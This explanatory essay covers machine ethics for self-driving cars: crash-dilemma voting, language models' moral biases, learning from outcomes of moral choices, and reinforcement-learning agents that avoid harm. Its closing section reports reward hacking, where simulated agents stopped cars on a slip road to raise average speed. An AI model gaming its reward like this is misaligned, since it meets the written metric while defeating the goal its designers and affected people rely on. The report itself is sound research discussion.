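Basl and Behrends raise a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if the voters were representative and their verdicts correct. They argue that developers who use machine learning decide how to train a car for every situation, not what it should do in one situation alone, and that training it to do better in rare crashes may make it worse at ordinary driving.

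They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would train the car only on ordinary driving, to keep it out of crashes, while the other would devote half the training data to unavoidable crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first car gets into 10 unavoidable crashes over some long distance and always makes the wrong choice, killing five people instead of one, for a total of 50 deaths. The second car always makes the right choice and kills one person each time, but it is worse at everyday driving and gets into 60 such crashes over the same distance, killing 60 people. Anyone who wants to minimise deaths should prefer the first car, despite its worse choices in crashes.

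On this view, trolley cases can still help people choose a general principle, such as saving the most lives, but it is a mistake to program a car to apply the verdict on a trolley case directly to a similar-looking crash.

Awad and colleagues argue that people should agree on how to resolve dilemmas however rare they are. This doesn't answer the objection, because agreeing on the right choice doesn't settle how much everyday safety to give up for it. A better answer is that Noothigattu and colleagues' system and the Ethical Decision Head would both be separate components that take over only when a collision is unavoidable, so training them need not reduce the training for ordinary driving.

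The answer is incomplete, because the car still needs a way to determine when the emergency component should take over. Goodall's "flying pass", a late lane change behind a stopped queue, shows how easily normal traffic can look like the start of a crash. If the component took over by mistake, it would choose a victim when nobody needed to be hurt. An end-to-end system, where one model does everything, may have no separate component to train, so Basl and Behrends' objection still applies to cars that use such a system.

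### Language models as voters

Collecting votes from people is slow, and some researchers have proposed using large language models instead of human participants in psychology experiments. If the models' moral judgements matched people's, a developer could generate millions of crash comparisons cheaply.

The study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, gives reasons not to. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they report asking GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would. The first experiment compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

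A second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite action. The human participants did not show this second bias. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across different types of dilemma and different ways of prompting the models.

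A bias towards "no" would be dangerous in training data for crashes. A model with this bias would tend to answer no to both "Should the car swerve?" and "Should the car stay on course?", even about the same crash. The car would stay on course if the first question were used and swerve if the second were. Whoever worded the questions would be deciding who got hit, probably without realising it. A developer could ask each question both ways and discard contradictory answers, but that would not remove the omission bias.

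In 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine language models four kinds of ethical dilemma involving protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law typically covers. All nine models had significant biases, which varied with the model and the dilemma. Open-source models, for example, had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Replacing human voters with a language model would therefore not remove the preferences that the German rules forbid, and switching models could change who is harmed.

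Even these findings may depend on the method. *Robustness of large language models* re-examined earlier research on language models' moral judgements and found that the earlier conclusions "cannot be upheld". The paper describes the models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, and calls for sounder experiments. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are also old, and newer ones may have different biases. A developer who wanted to use a language model as a voter would have to test that particular model on the exact questions it would answer.

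### What happened after the choice

None of these systems learned from how a crash turned out. The Moral Machine specified every outcome in advance. After 13 dilemmas, users saw a summary of whom they had spared most and how their priorities compared with the average of other users. This feedback was about opinion and may have influenced people who played another session.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system stopped learning when they averaged the weights. If a car using it hit somebody, the crash might show that its sensors had miscounted the pedestrians, but the weights would stay the same until somebody collected more votes. The language models also received no information about what would have followed from their answers.

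In the 2017 driving study, the scene froze and faded to black just before the impact, so drivers never saw the collision they had chosen. They learned from an outcome only in the practice run, where anyone who hit one of the three traffic pylons had to start again until they avoided them all.

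## What people learn from the outcomes of moral dilemmas

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people 13 moral dilemmas in a row. Unlike the drivers in the 2017 virtual-reality study, these participants learned the consequences of each choice before they reached the next dilemma. In four experiments with a total of 2,328 participants, people moved towards whichever way of deciding had led to better outcomes. They clearly learned something from the outcomes, but it is less clear whether they learned about facts or about values.

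### The man on the ladder

In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and passengers are escaping up a rope ladder. The participant is halfway up, and a man on the rungs below has frozen with fear or cold, blocking everyone behind him. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the others reach the deck. Cost-benefit reasoning favours pushing him, while the rule against killing forbids it.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In "CBR Success" (CBR stands for cost-benefit reasoning), pushing the man saves all the other passengers, and if the participant leaves him there, everyone below drowns. In "Rule Success", the ladder falls with the man if the participant pushes him, so the others drown too. If the participant leaves him alone, he soon stumbles and falls off, and the others climb to safety.

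The other dilemmas worked the same way. They included whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders and whether to quit a job in a laboratory that experiments on animals. One strategy always ended well and the other always ended badly, though nobody told the participants this. Most who said they had considered the outcomes seemed unaware of the pattern.

In the first experiment (387 participants), the share of the CBR Success group choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last. In the Rule Success group, it fell from 56% to 44%. These changes are modest for such consistent feedback. Almost a third of the CBR Success group still followed the rule in the final dilemma, even though following a rule had never ended well for them.

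### Learning from surprise

The simplest account of this learning comes from reinforcement learning. A person attaches a value to each strategy and updates it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how much each error changes the value.

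Suppose a participant starts with a value of 0 for both strategies and has a learning rate of 0.5. She pushes the man, the others survive, and she rates this outcome 60 on the experiment's scale from −100 to 100, which the researchers convert to 0.6. The value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to

0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.3

If her next cost-benefit choice turns out equally well, the value rises to 0.45. The second increase is smaller because she already expected a fairly good result. If the choice after that ends in a disaster she rates at −80, the value drops to

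0.45 + 0.5 × (−0.8 − 0.45) = −0.175

A single bad surprise has wiped out both successes.

Another formula converts the two values into the probability of choosing each strategy. It multiplies the gap between the values by a number that reflects how consistently the person picks the higher-valued strategy, then applies the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model. If that number is 2, a gap of 0.45 in favor of cost-benefit reasoning gives a 71% chance that she will use it next time.

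This rule keeps only a running score. Maier and colleagues also tested a model that estimates how often each strategy ends well. For cost-benefit reasoning, it might start with two assumed good results and two assumed bad ones, giving an estimated 50% chance of success. After three good outcomes, the count is five good results out of seven, or 71%. This counting model described many more participants than the running score, but they did not design the experiment to distinguish between the two.

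### What the lesson is about

A participant who pushes the man and sees the others survive might conclude that pushing people off ladders can be right, that acting is better than standing by, or that weighing consequences is a good way to decide. Only the last lesson would help her with the laboratory job, where the proposed action is to quit but weighing consequences favours staying. Maier and colleagues call learning this last kind of lesson metacognitive learning, because it concerns a person's own way of making decisions.

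The researchers varied which strategy favoured action so that they could distinguish learning about the strategies from a simple habit of acting. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured the proposed action in eight dilemmas, and the moral rule favoured it in the other five. A participant who had merely learned to say yes would therefore have done well in some dilemmas and badly in others.

In the last three experiments, a model of metacognitive learning best fitted 86% to 93% of participants in the CBR Success condition, but only 28% to 42% in the Rule Success condition. Most of the others in Rule Success fitted a model of learning whether to act. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules, so learning that "do not kill" works well in a dilemma on a ferry teaches someone little about a dilemma involving fraud.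 They have not tested this explanation, but could do so by using the same rule in every dilemma.

A developer would face the same problem after a crash. If a car brakes for a cyclist and no one is hurt, the developer cannot tell from the outcome alone whether it supports braking, protecting cyclists, or the whole method of calculating risk.

### From dilemmas to donations

The learning also affected how people donated real money. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities. The cost-benefit option was a charity that promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. The other charity supports conventional research. The researchers later carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

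Participants from CBR Success gave an average of £97.70 to the charity promoting infection trials, compared with £86.73 from participants in Rule Success. This difference was only just statistically significant. The third experiment had more than twice as many people and three donation decisions, but it found no clear difference across all participants, only among those whose earlier choices showed strong signs of metacognitive learning.

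In the fourth experiment, the researchers presented the donation task as an unrelated study from another university. Participants completed it an average of about two hours after the dilemmas, and metacognitive learners again donated in line with what they had learned. This makes it unlikely that people were just trying to please the experimenters.

Focusing on these learners weakens the comparison, however, because the researchers identified them from choices made after random assignment. Someone who had always favoured cost-benefit reasoning could look like a learner in CBR Success, and would probably have given more to the infection trials anyway. The evidence on people's stated convictions is stronger because it comes from the whole randomly assigned groups. In each of the first three experiments, participants from CBR Success were more willing to endorse harming some people to help others.

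### Model-free and model-based learning

The running score is an example of model-free learning, which attaches a value directly to a choice according to how well that choice has worked before. The counting model is an example of model-based learning, which builds a model of how choices lead to outcomes and uses it to decide what to do.

Cushman (2013), a psychologist, used this distinction from machine learning to explain moral judgement. In his account, model-free learning produces a direct aversion to acts such as hitting, while model-based learning supports reasoning about consequences. He cites an experiment in which people performed pretend violence, such as shooting somebody with a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. Watching somebody else do this did not have the same effect. Cushman thinks model-free learning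 could also explain omission bias, because a value attached to an action needs an action to trigger it.

In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) designed a task to find out which kind of learning people use in a moral dilemma. Each of the 130 participants played a railway employee and had to decide 125 times where to direct a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous pathogens.

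The left track leads to a city's reservoir. If the wagon explodes there, about 100 people catch a disease that kills roughly 2% of its victims. The right track is closed because a colleague is working on it, and the wagon may kill him. Choosing the left track follows the rules, since it obeys the closure sign and avoids directing the wagon at a person. The right track is the cost-benefit option, because it risks one death instead of about two deaths and 98 illnesses. Participants had to pick a track, so neither option counted as doing nothing.

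The wagon went where the participant sent it in 70% of trials (a common transition). In the other 30%, a computer error sent it down the other track (a rare transition). Either track could end well, because the wagon might stay intact in the reservoir or the colleague might get out of the way. The chance of a good outcome on each track drifted between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

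### One wagon, two lessons

Suppose a participant chooses the closed track, but the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir by mistake. The wagon stays intact and nobody is harmed. A good outcome counts as 1, every value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

A model-free learner credits the outcome to the choice. The value of choosing the closed track rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and the value of choosing the reservoir stays at 0, so the learner will probably choose the closed track again.

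A model-based learner gives the credit to the place where the wagon ended up. The reservoir now has a value of 0.5 as a destination, while the closed track still has 0. The learner then works out where each choice is likely to lead:

Choosing the closed track: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Choosing the reservoir: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

This learner will probably switch to the reservoir. The same outcome, an intact wagon, has made one person more likely to weigh costs and benefits and the other more likely to follow the rule.

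Most people seem to use both kinds of learning. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each participant's choices, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%. At that weight, the closed track scores 0.34 and the reservoir 0.16, so the average participant would lean towards repeating a choice that had succeeded only because of the computer's mistake.

The researchers measured how often participants repeated their previous choice.

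| Where the wagon went | Repeated after a good outcome | Repeated after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Down the chosen track (common) | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Down the other track (rare) | 88.6% | 88.7% |

After a common transition, both kinds of learning favour repeating a successful choice, and participants did so slightly more often. After a rare transition, model-free learning still favours repeating it, but model-based learning favours switching. In that case, the outcome made almost no difference to participants' choices, as expected if the two kinds of learning roughly cancelled out.

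These effects are small. Participants repeated their choice nearly nine times in ten regardless of the outcome, and even after a common transition, the outcome changed that rate by only about three percentage points. Because every trial used the same dilemma, participants may have been learning about a particular track or key instead of a moral strategy. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to vary the dilemmas.

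Credit assignment can go wrong in the same way after a crash or near miss. Suppose a car's software orders a swerve, but the car skids on ice, stays in its lane and stops safely. Training that rewards the order would make swerving more common, even though staying in the lane avoided the crash. The developer needs a record of what the car did as well as what the software ordered.

People may be especially likely to make this mistake when someone else gets hurt. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, had 36 people choose between pictures that could lead to painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. The weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. After a shock to the stranger, they were more likely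 to change their choice, whether or not the shock had followed a rare transition. A company could likewise abandon a good policy after an injury that had little to do with it.

### Who decided what would work

Participants in CBR Success learned to trust cost-benefit reasoning, and participants in Rule Success learned to trust moral rules. Both groups drew sensible conclusions from the outcomes they saw, but the experimenters had chosen those outcomes in advance. The two lessons are opposites, so they cannot both be true in general. Maier and colleagues do not claim to know which strategy works better in real life, and they doubt that the same one is better in every part of it.

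In both conditions of the ferry dilemma, the good ending is that the man dies and the others survive, and the bad ending is that they all die. Participants already knew which ending was worse. The conditions differed in whether the ladder would fall and whether the man would fall off by himself, so the outcomes could teach participants facts about the world.

Other results from the second experiment also suggest that participants mainly learned facts. They read new dilemmas and estimated how likely each option was to end well. When cost-benefit reasoning favoured acting, people from CBR Success rated acting as 8 points more likely to end well than not acting, on a 100-point scale. People from Rule Success rated it 5 points less likely. Participants' feelings about harmful acts did not detectably change. Both groups reported similar distress when they imagined firing a prop gun at a fellow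 actor. Ratings of how morally right an action was changed less consistently than choices did, though some participants may have thought the question was about the act apart from its consequences.

The change in people's stated convictions is harder to explain this way. Participants in the CBR Success group may have become more accepting of harm for a greater good because they now expected it to work, or because they objected to it less. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations, so some value learning remains possible.

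In the wagon task, the researchers left even less room for learning about values. Their model scored every good outcome as 1 and every bad one as −1, so a dead colleague counted as much as 100 people with a dangerous disease. Participants may have disagreed, but the model could not represent this. Tahmasebi and colleagues say future work should measure how people experience the outcomes.

Feedback can teach people almost any standard. In experiments described in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, researchers set arbitrary rules about which behaviour was morally correct, and participants settled on a dominant response within 30 trials. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people learn in a similar way whose welfare to consider. In its simulations, markets rewarded agents for cooperating with strangers, while other environments rewarded agents for exploiting them.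 Agents could learn successfully from outcomes in both settings, but few people would say that both groups were making moral progress.

What people learn also depends on which consequences they notice. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Lieder, summarises his finding that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others later give those others more consideration. Those who attend mainly to effects on their own group become more tribal. A carmaker that followed up injuries to its passengers but heard little about injured pedestrians could learn a similarly narrow lesson, even if its records were accurate.

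### Sound decisions that end badly

In the fourth experiment, 61% of participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision. People often judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have good reason not to.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Bypass surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

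The students had the same information about the risks in both cases, so the doctor's decision was equally good in both. It was also a reasonable one. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to patients who survive the surgery, the average age at death with the operation would be

0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8

This is almost four years more than without the operation. About eight in 100 such patients will die from the operation, but those deaths are not evidence that the doctor chose badly. Baron and Hershey use the term "outcome bias" for the error of letting the result change the rating of a decision. Their sample was very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and again found that outcomes affected people's ratings.

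The people who score crashes in Goodall's Phase 2 could make the same error. Hiding the result from them would help, and so would asking them to rate the decision using only the information available to the software at the time.

Philosophers call a related puzzle moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the term and expected it to sound like a contradiction, because people usually think morality should not depend on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the underlying idea the control principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of one of them, neither seems more blameworthy than the other.

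Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argues that people's ordinary judgements often violate this principle. He imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself if a child runs into the road and dies because the brakes fail to stop the truck in time, but he has little to blame himself for if no child appears, although his negligence is the same in both cases. Nagel suggests that blame in such cases seems to depend on the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. A driver who was not at fault may feel terrible but has no reason to blame himself.

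Decisions under uncertainty are harder to explain, because the result can seem to change the verdict on them from bad to good. Williams's example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family to devote himself to art. Williams thinks we judge Gauguin differently depending on how things turned out, though Gauguin could not have known the outcome when he left. Nagel finds it irrational to hold people responsible for what is due to fate, but he also thinks we can't simply stop making such judgements, and he offers no solution.

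Nagel describes a parent who has left a baby in a running bath and is rushing upstairs. The parent already knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if not. Opening the bathroom door shows which judgement applies, but the parent had made both on the stairs. Even people who accept moral luck therefore need not learn a new value from the outcome.

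Suppose two cars in a fleet have the same faulty braking software, and one hits a child while the other drives down an empty street. The difference in outcome is only luck. The developer should correct the software in both cars, even if no child ever appears in front of either. Zoox did roughly this in 2025, when it changed its software after a near miss.

### What a run of outcomes can show

People have much better reason to learn from outcomes when there are many of them. One death during surgery is weak evidence about a surgeon's judgement, but 30 deaths in 100 operations, when the estimated death rate was 8%, would suggest that the estimate was wrong or that the surgeon was choosing the wrong patients. Similarly, someone who breaks rules for the greater good and keeps getting bad results has reason to distrust that strategy, even if each attempt seemed sensible at the time.

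Baron and Hershey accept this and compare it to drawing cards. We can learn about the next draw from each card if we don't know how many red cards the deck contains, but not if we know it is an ordinary deck and return each card after drawing it. Outcomes are therefore useful when the probabilities are uncertain and the decisions are similar enough that the outcome of one is evidence about the next.

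Maier and colleagues gave their participants unusually clear feedback, since each strategy always succeeded or always failed. In real life, one strategy might end well 70% of the time and another 30%. Someone who tried each of them six times would have about a 12% chance of seeing the worse strategy do at least as well as the better one. With 30 tries each, that chance falls well below 1%. But if the success rates were 70% and 60%, it would take about 180 tries of each before the gap was twice its standard error. Maier and colleagues report early evidence that people can still learn when a strategy works only 70% of the time.

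They are optimistic about moral learning where feedback is frequent, prompt and accurate. Ordinary driving can meet these conditions for facts such as how often cyclists pull out around parked vans. Serious crashes usually do not, because similar ones may be tens of millions of miles apart, as Cruise estimated. A crash also shows the result of only one choice, just as the ferry passenger who pushes the man never finds out whether the man would have fallen without the push.

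Simulation can supply the missing cases and alternatives. But programmers would have to decide how the simulated cyclist reacts and how badly each collision injures her, much as Maier and colleagues decided whether the ladder would fall.

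## Simulated agents that learn from rewards for avoiding harm

Developers can simulate a collision between a car and a cyclist thousands of times without hurting anyone. They don't have to wait for real crashes, which could be tens of millions of miles apart for a crash like Cruise's. Researchers use simulators to train agents, which are programs that learn from rewards through reinforcement learning. If the reward falls whenever a simulated person is hurt, the agent learns to avoid whatever its designers have counted as harm.

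### Running the same crash again

To compare two actions in the same accident, the simulator stores everyone's position and speed two seconds before impact. The agent brakes, the simulator calculates the outcome, and the agent receives its reward. The simulator then restores the same starting point and the agent swerves instead. The second run shows what would have happened if the agent had swerved, which can't be observed after a real crash. It also helps with credit assignment, which means working out how each action affected the reward, because the developer can change one action and keep everything else the same.

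The second run is only as realistic as the simulator's model of how people behave. Li and Okhrin trained their agent on Waymo's recordings of traffic in six American cities. They used a trained network to predict where other vehicles would go, but for pedestrians and cyclists they took the path the real person had followed and added random noise. Suppose a recorded cyclist rode in a straight line because the real car stayed well behind her. If the agent tries to squeeze past, the risk calculation still uses roughly that line, though a real cyclist might wobble or brake. Li and Okhrin list better predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as a next step.

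The model of injuries matters just as much. Li and Okhrin estimate the harm to each party in a collision, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

H = 1 / (1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177 · Δv − c))

Here Δv is the speed at which the two parties collide, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass, and c corrects for side and rear impacts. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, Δv is 9.4 metres per second for her and 0.6 for the car. Without c, her harm is 0.058 and the driver's is 0.013. The formula uses the same coefficients for everybody, so mass is the only difference it counts between a cyclist and a driver with a seat belt and an airbag. Her harm is therefore less than five times the driver's, which is probably far too low. Simulating more crashes would not correct the error, because the simulator would apply the same formula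 to each.

An agent may also fit its driving too closely to the simulator's roads. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists failures that include overfitting to the geometry of the original environment and late braking in fog.

### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to spare designers the work of listing every harm. The designer writes a reward only for the task, such as driving without collisions, and the agent learns ethics from records of people doing all sorts of other things, which are easy to collect. Wu and Lin assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve.

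Their method compares how likely the agent is to take an action with how likely people are to take it in the same situation, and adds an extra reward:

- −c_n · D, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it
- +c_p · D, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people usually take it
- 0 in all other cases

The designer sets c_n and c_p, which control the strength of the penalty and the bonus, and the thresholds for "almost never" and "usually". D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

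D = Σ P_agent(a) · ln(P_agent(a) / P_people(a))

Suppose an injured animal is lying in the car's lane. The agent drives straight 80% of the time and moves to each side 10% of the time. People drive straight 2% of the time and move to each side 49% of the time. D is then about 2.6. If c_n is 1, the agent loses 2.6 points for driving straight, and it soon learns to change lanes.

This formula does not measure injury. If people avoided a cardboard box as consistently as they avoided an injured animal, the agent would receive the same penalty for hitting either.

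Wu and Lin tested the method on a simulated road where the agent drove faster than all the other cars and could go straight, left or right. Badly injured cats lay in some of the lanes, representing any vulnerable person or animal in the road. The basic reward subtracted 20 points for hitting another car and added 0.5 for driving straight, but had no penalty for hitting a cat. With ethics shaping, the agent hit significantly fewer cats, while its total reward and number of collisions with cars did not change significantly.

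In a second task, elderly people with dementia were trapped in the traffic, and the agent could rescue them by driving through their positions. It learned to do so, with a slightly lower total reward and about as many collisions as before. The basic reward covered neither the cats nor the elderly people, so the agent learned from the human data to steer away from the cats and towards the elderly people.

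But Wu and Lin generated this human data with a program instead of collecting it from people. The program moved partly at random and followed ethical rules they had written. In the first driving task, it gave avoiding cats priority over avoiding collisions with cars, which many drivers would reject. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a rule from examples of behaviour, but it could not test whether most real behaviour is ethical.

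On real roads, the assumption could fail where bad driving is common. If 70% of drivers pass cyclists too closely, and the designer counts any action taken by more than 60% of drivers as usual, a careful agent would get a bonus for passing too closely. The method would also help little in rare emergencies. When there are no records for a situation, the formula for human behaviour gives every action the same probability, so the agent gets no extra reward for any of them.

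### Moral theories that vote

Ethics shaping relies on people agreeing about what is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assumed that people disagree. Their agent follows several ethical theories at once. Each theory has a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct, and the credences add up to 100%.

Ecoffet and Lehman use a voting system in which each theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its scores. The simplest method, multiplying each theory's scores by its credence and adding them up, would let a theory that scored outcomes in thousands overwhelm one that scored them in single digits, and nobody knows how to convert utilitarian points into deontological points.

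The experiments used grid worlds, simple simulations in which a trolley moves one square at a time. In one, the trolley is heading for a group of, say, five people. The agent can walk to a switch and divert the trolley onto a track with two people, or push a large man in front of the trolley. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

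Variance voting puts the theories' scores on the same scale. For each theory, the computer subtracts the average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. It then multiplies the results by the theories' credences and adds them up. If this is the only decision and each theory has a credence of 50%, the vote goes as follows.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
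|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The agent diverts the trolley, although neither theory ranks that option first. With these scores, it does so whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. It pushes the man if the credence is higher and does nothing if it is lower.

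Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which each theory has a budget of votes to spend strategically. In this dilemma, the theory with the higher credence won outright, so an agent with 51% credence in utilitarianism would push the man. Agents almost never chose the compromise.

Variance voting has a different weakness. Adding an option that both theories rank last can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit five, and utilitarianism has a credence of 60%. Diverting gets a total of 0.20 and doing nothing gets −0.20, so the agent diverts the trolley. Now add such an option, one that harms 300 people. The gap between one victim and five becomes tiny on the utilitarian scale, so the utilitarian vote hardly favours diverting. Both totals rise, but doing nothing now wins by 0.74 to 0.67, and the agent lets the trolley hit the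 five. A car using this method might change its decision about swerving because somebody had added a terrible manoeuvre to its list of options.

These agents learned by trial and error which movements led to which results. The designers had fixed the theories, their scores and their credences beforehand. When the trolley hits five people, the agent receives the preset scores of −5 from one theory and 0 from the other, so the result gives it no reason to trust either theory more. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a future agent might revise its credences from experience, but they leave open how.

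### Training a driver under a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin's 2025 system, EthicAR, moved from grid worlds to recorded city traffic. To keep the agent's total risk below a set limit, training maximises

J − λ · (D − η)

where J is the expected total reward for driving, D the expected total cost for risk and η the limit. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls towards zero once it complies. An agent that takes too many risks therefore finds them more and more expensive.

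The researchers trained agents using two risk scores. The ethical score combined the Munich planner's measures of average risk, unequal risk and worst possible harm, with equal weights. The selfish score covered only the risk to the agent's own car. For comparison, they removed one part of the system at a time: the extra replay of dangerous moments, the agent's memory of the previous few moments, or the risk limit. When they removed the limit, they subtracted the risk score from the reward instead. They trained a last agent on the driving reward alone.

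Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 recorded scenes. Li and Okhrin then tested them on 75 new scenes. The table gives average risks, using the strictest limit (0.6) for agents that had a limit.

| Agent | Training cost | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Full system | Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Without extra replay | Ethical | 0.165 | 0.049 |
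| Without extra replay | Selfish | 0.154 | 0.044 |
| Without memory | Ethical | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Without memory | Selfish | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| Without a limit | Ethical | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Without a limit | Selfish | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Driving reward only | None | 0.398 | 0.082 |

With the ethical cost, the full system imposed 82% less risk on others than the agent with the driving reward alone. It also had the lowest risk to its own car, which Li and Okhrin attribute to cooperation making traffic safer for everyone. At the loosest limit, 1.0, however, the selfish version protected its own car slightly better.

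The full system with the selfish cost also put others at less risk than any of the simpler agents with the ethical cost. Without memory, the ethical cost produced more risk to others than the selfish one. A developer who specifies good values can therefore still get a worse driver than a competitor with selfish values and a better learning method. With the middle limit, 0.75, however, two of the simpler ethical agents did slightly better than the selfish full system. Risks also varied a lot within each group, so the gap between 0.071 and 0.099 is less certain than the gap between either figure and 0.398.

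In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent with only the driving reward overtook much too closely, as did the agents without extra replay or memory. The full system stayed behind the cyclist. In another scene, a car turned into the agent's path although the agent had right of way. Two of the agents hit the car, while the full system gave way.

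The scenes are useful evidence because the risk scores come from the same formula the agents learned to keep low. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts than comparison systems with similar success at the driving task. This result covers two benchmarks and five training runs with different random starts.

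### The same crashes with different weights

Li and Okhrin weighted everyone's risk equally but point out that a developer could give pedestrians and cyclists more weight. In an invented example, a cyclist suddenly slows down just ahead of a car. Another car is following the first, and there is traffic in the oncoming lane. The agent tries three manoeuvres 1,000 times each.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclists injured | Car occupants injured | Harm, cyclist weight 1 | Harm, cyclist weight 2 | Harm, cyclist weight 5 |
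|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 60 | 10 | **70** | 130 | 310 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 70 | 90 | **110** | 170 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 5 | 130 | 135 | 140 | **155** |

Each injured car occupant counts as one point of harm, and each injured cyclist counts as one, two or five. The agent learns the average harm from each manoeuvre and settles on the one with the least, shown in bold. The same 3,000 simulated runs can therefore teach it three different manoeuvres, depending on how many points a cyclist counts for. It changes from gentle to hard braking at 1.5 points, and from hard braking to swerving at 4.

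As with the cyclist's broken leg, more runs might move those two thresholds but would not show which weight the developer should use. The weight is also hard to infer from the car's behaviour after training, because anyone who saw the car brake hard would know only that the weight was probably between 1.5 and 4. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the related criticism that researchers in the field usually combine several aims into a single number, which obscures the trade-offs between them.

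### Earning the reward without avoiding the harm

Even with the right weights, an agent may score well in a way its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent maximises the reward exactly as written, so it is not deliberately cheating.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example from a traffic simulation in which an agent controlled cars merging onto a motorway. The designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a higher average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Agents with small neural networks merged normally. Agents with larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

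The researchers tried nine faulty rewards across four simulations. In five cases, more capable agents did worse at the real goal, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain level of capability. A developer who had tested only a small network might have seen no sign of the problem.

Rewards for avoiding harm have similar gaps. If the reward counts collisions instead of injuries, the agent loses no more for hitting a pedestrian than for scraping a parked car. If it counts only the agent's own collisions, the agent can cut in front of a truck and force it into somebody else without losing any reward.

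Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 publications and found flaws in nearly all. Thirteen rewarded particular ways of driving instead of good results. For example, one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

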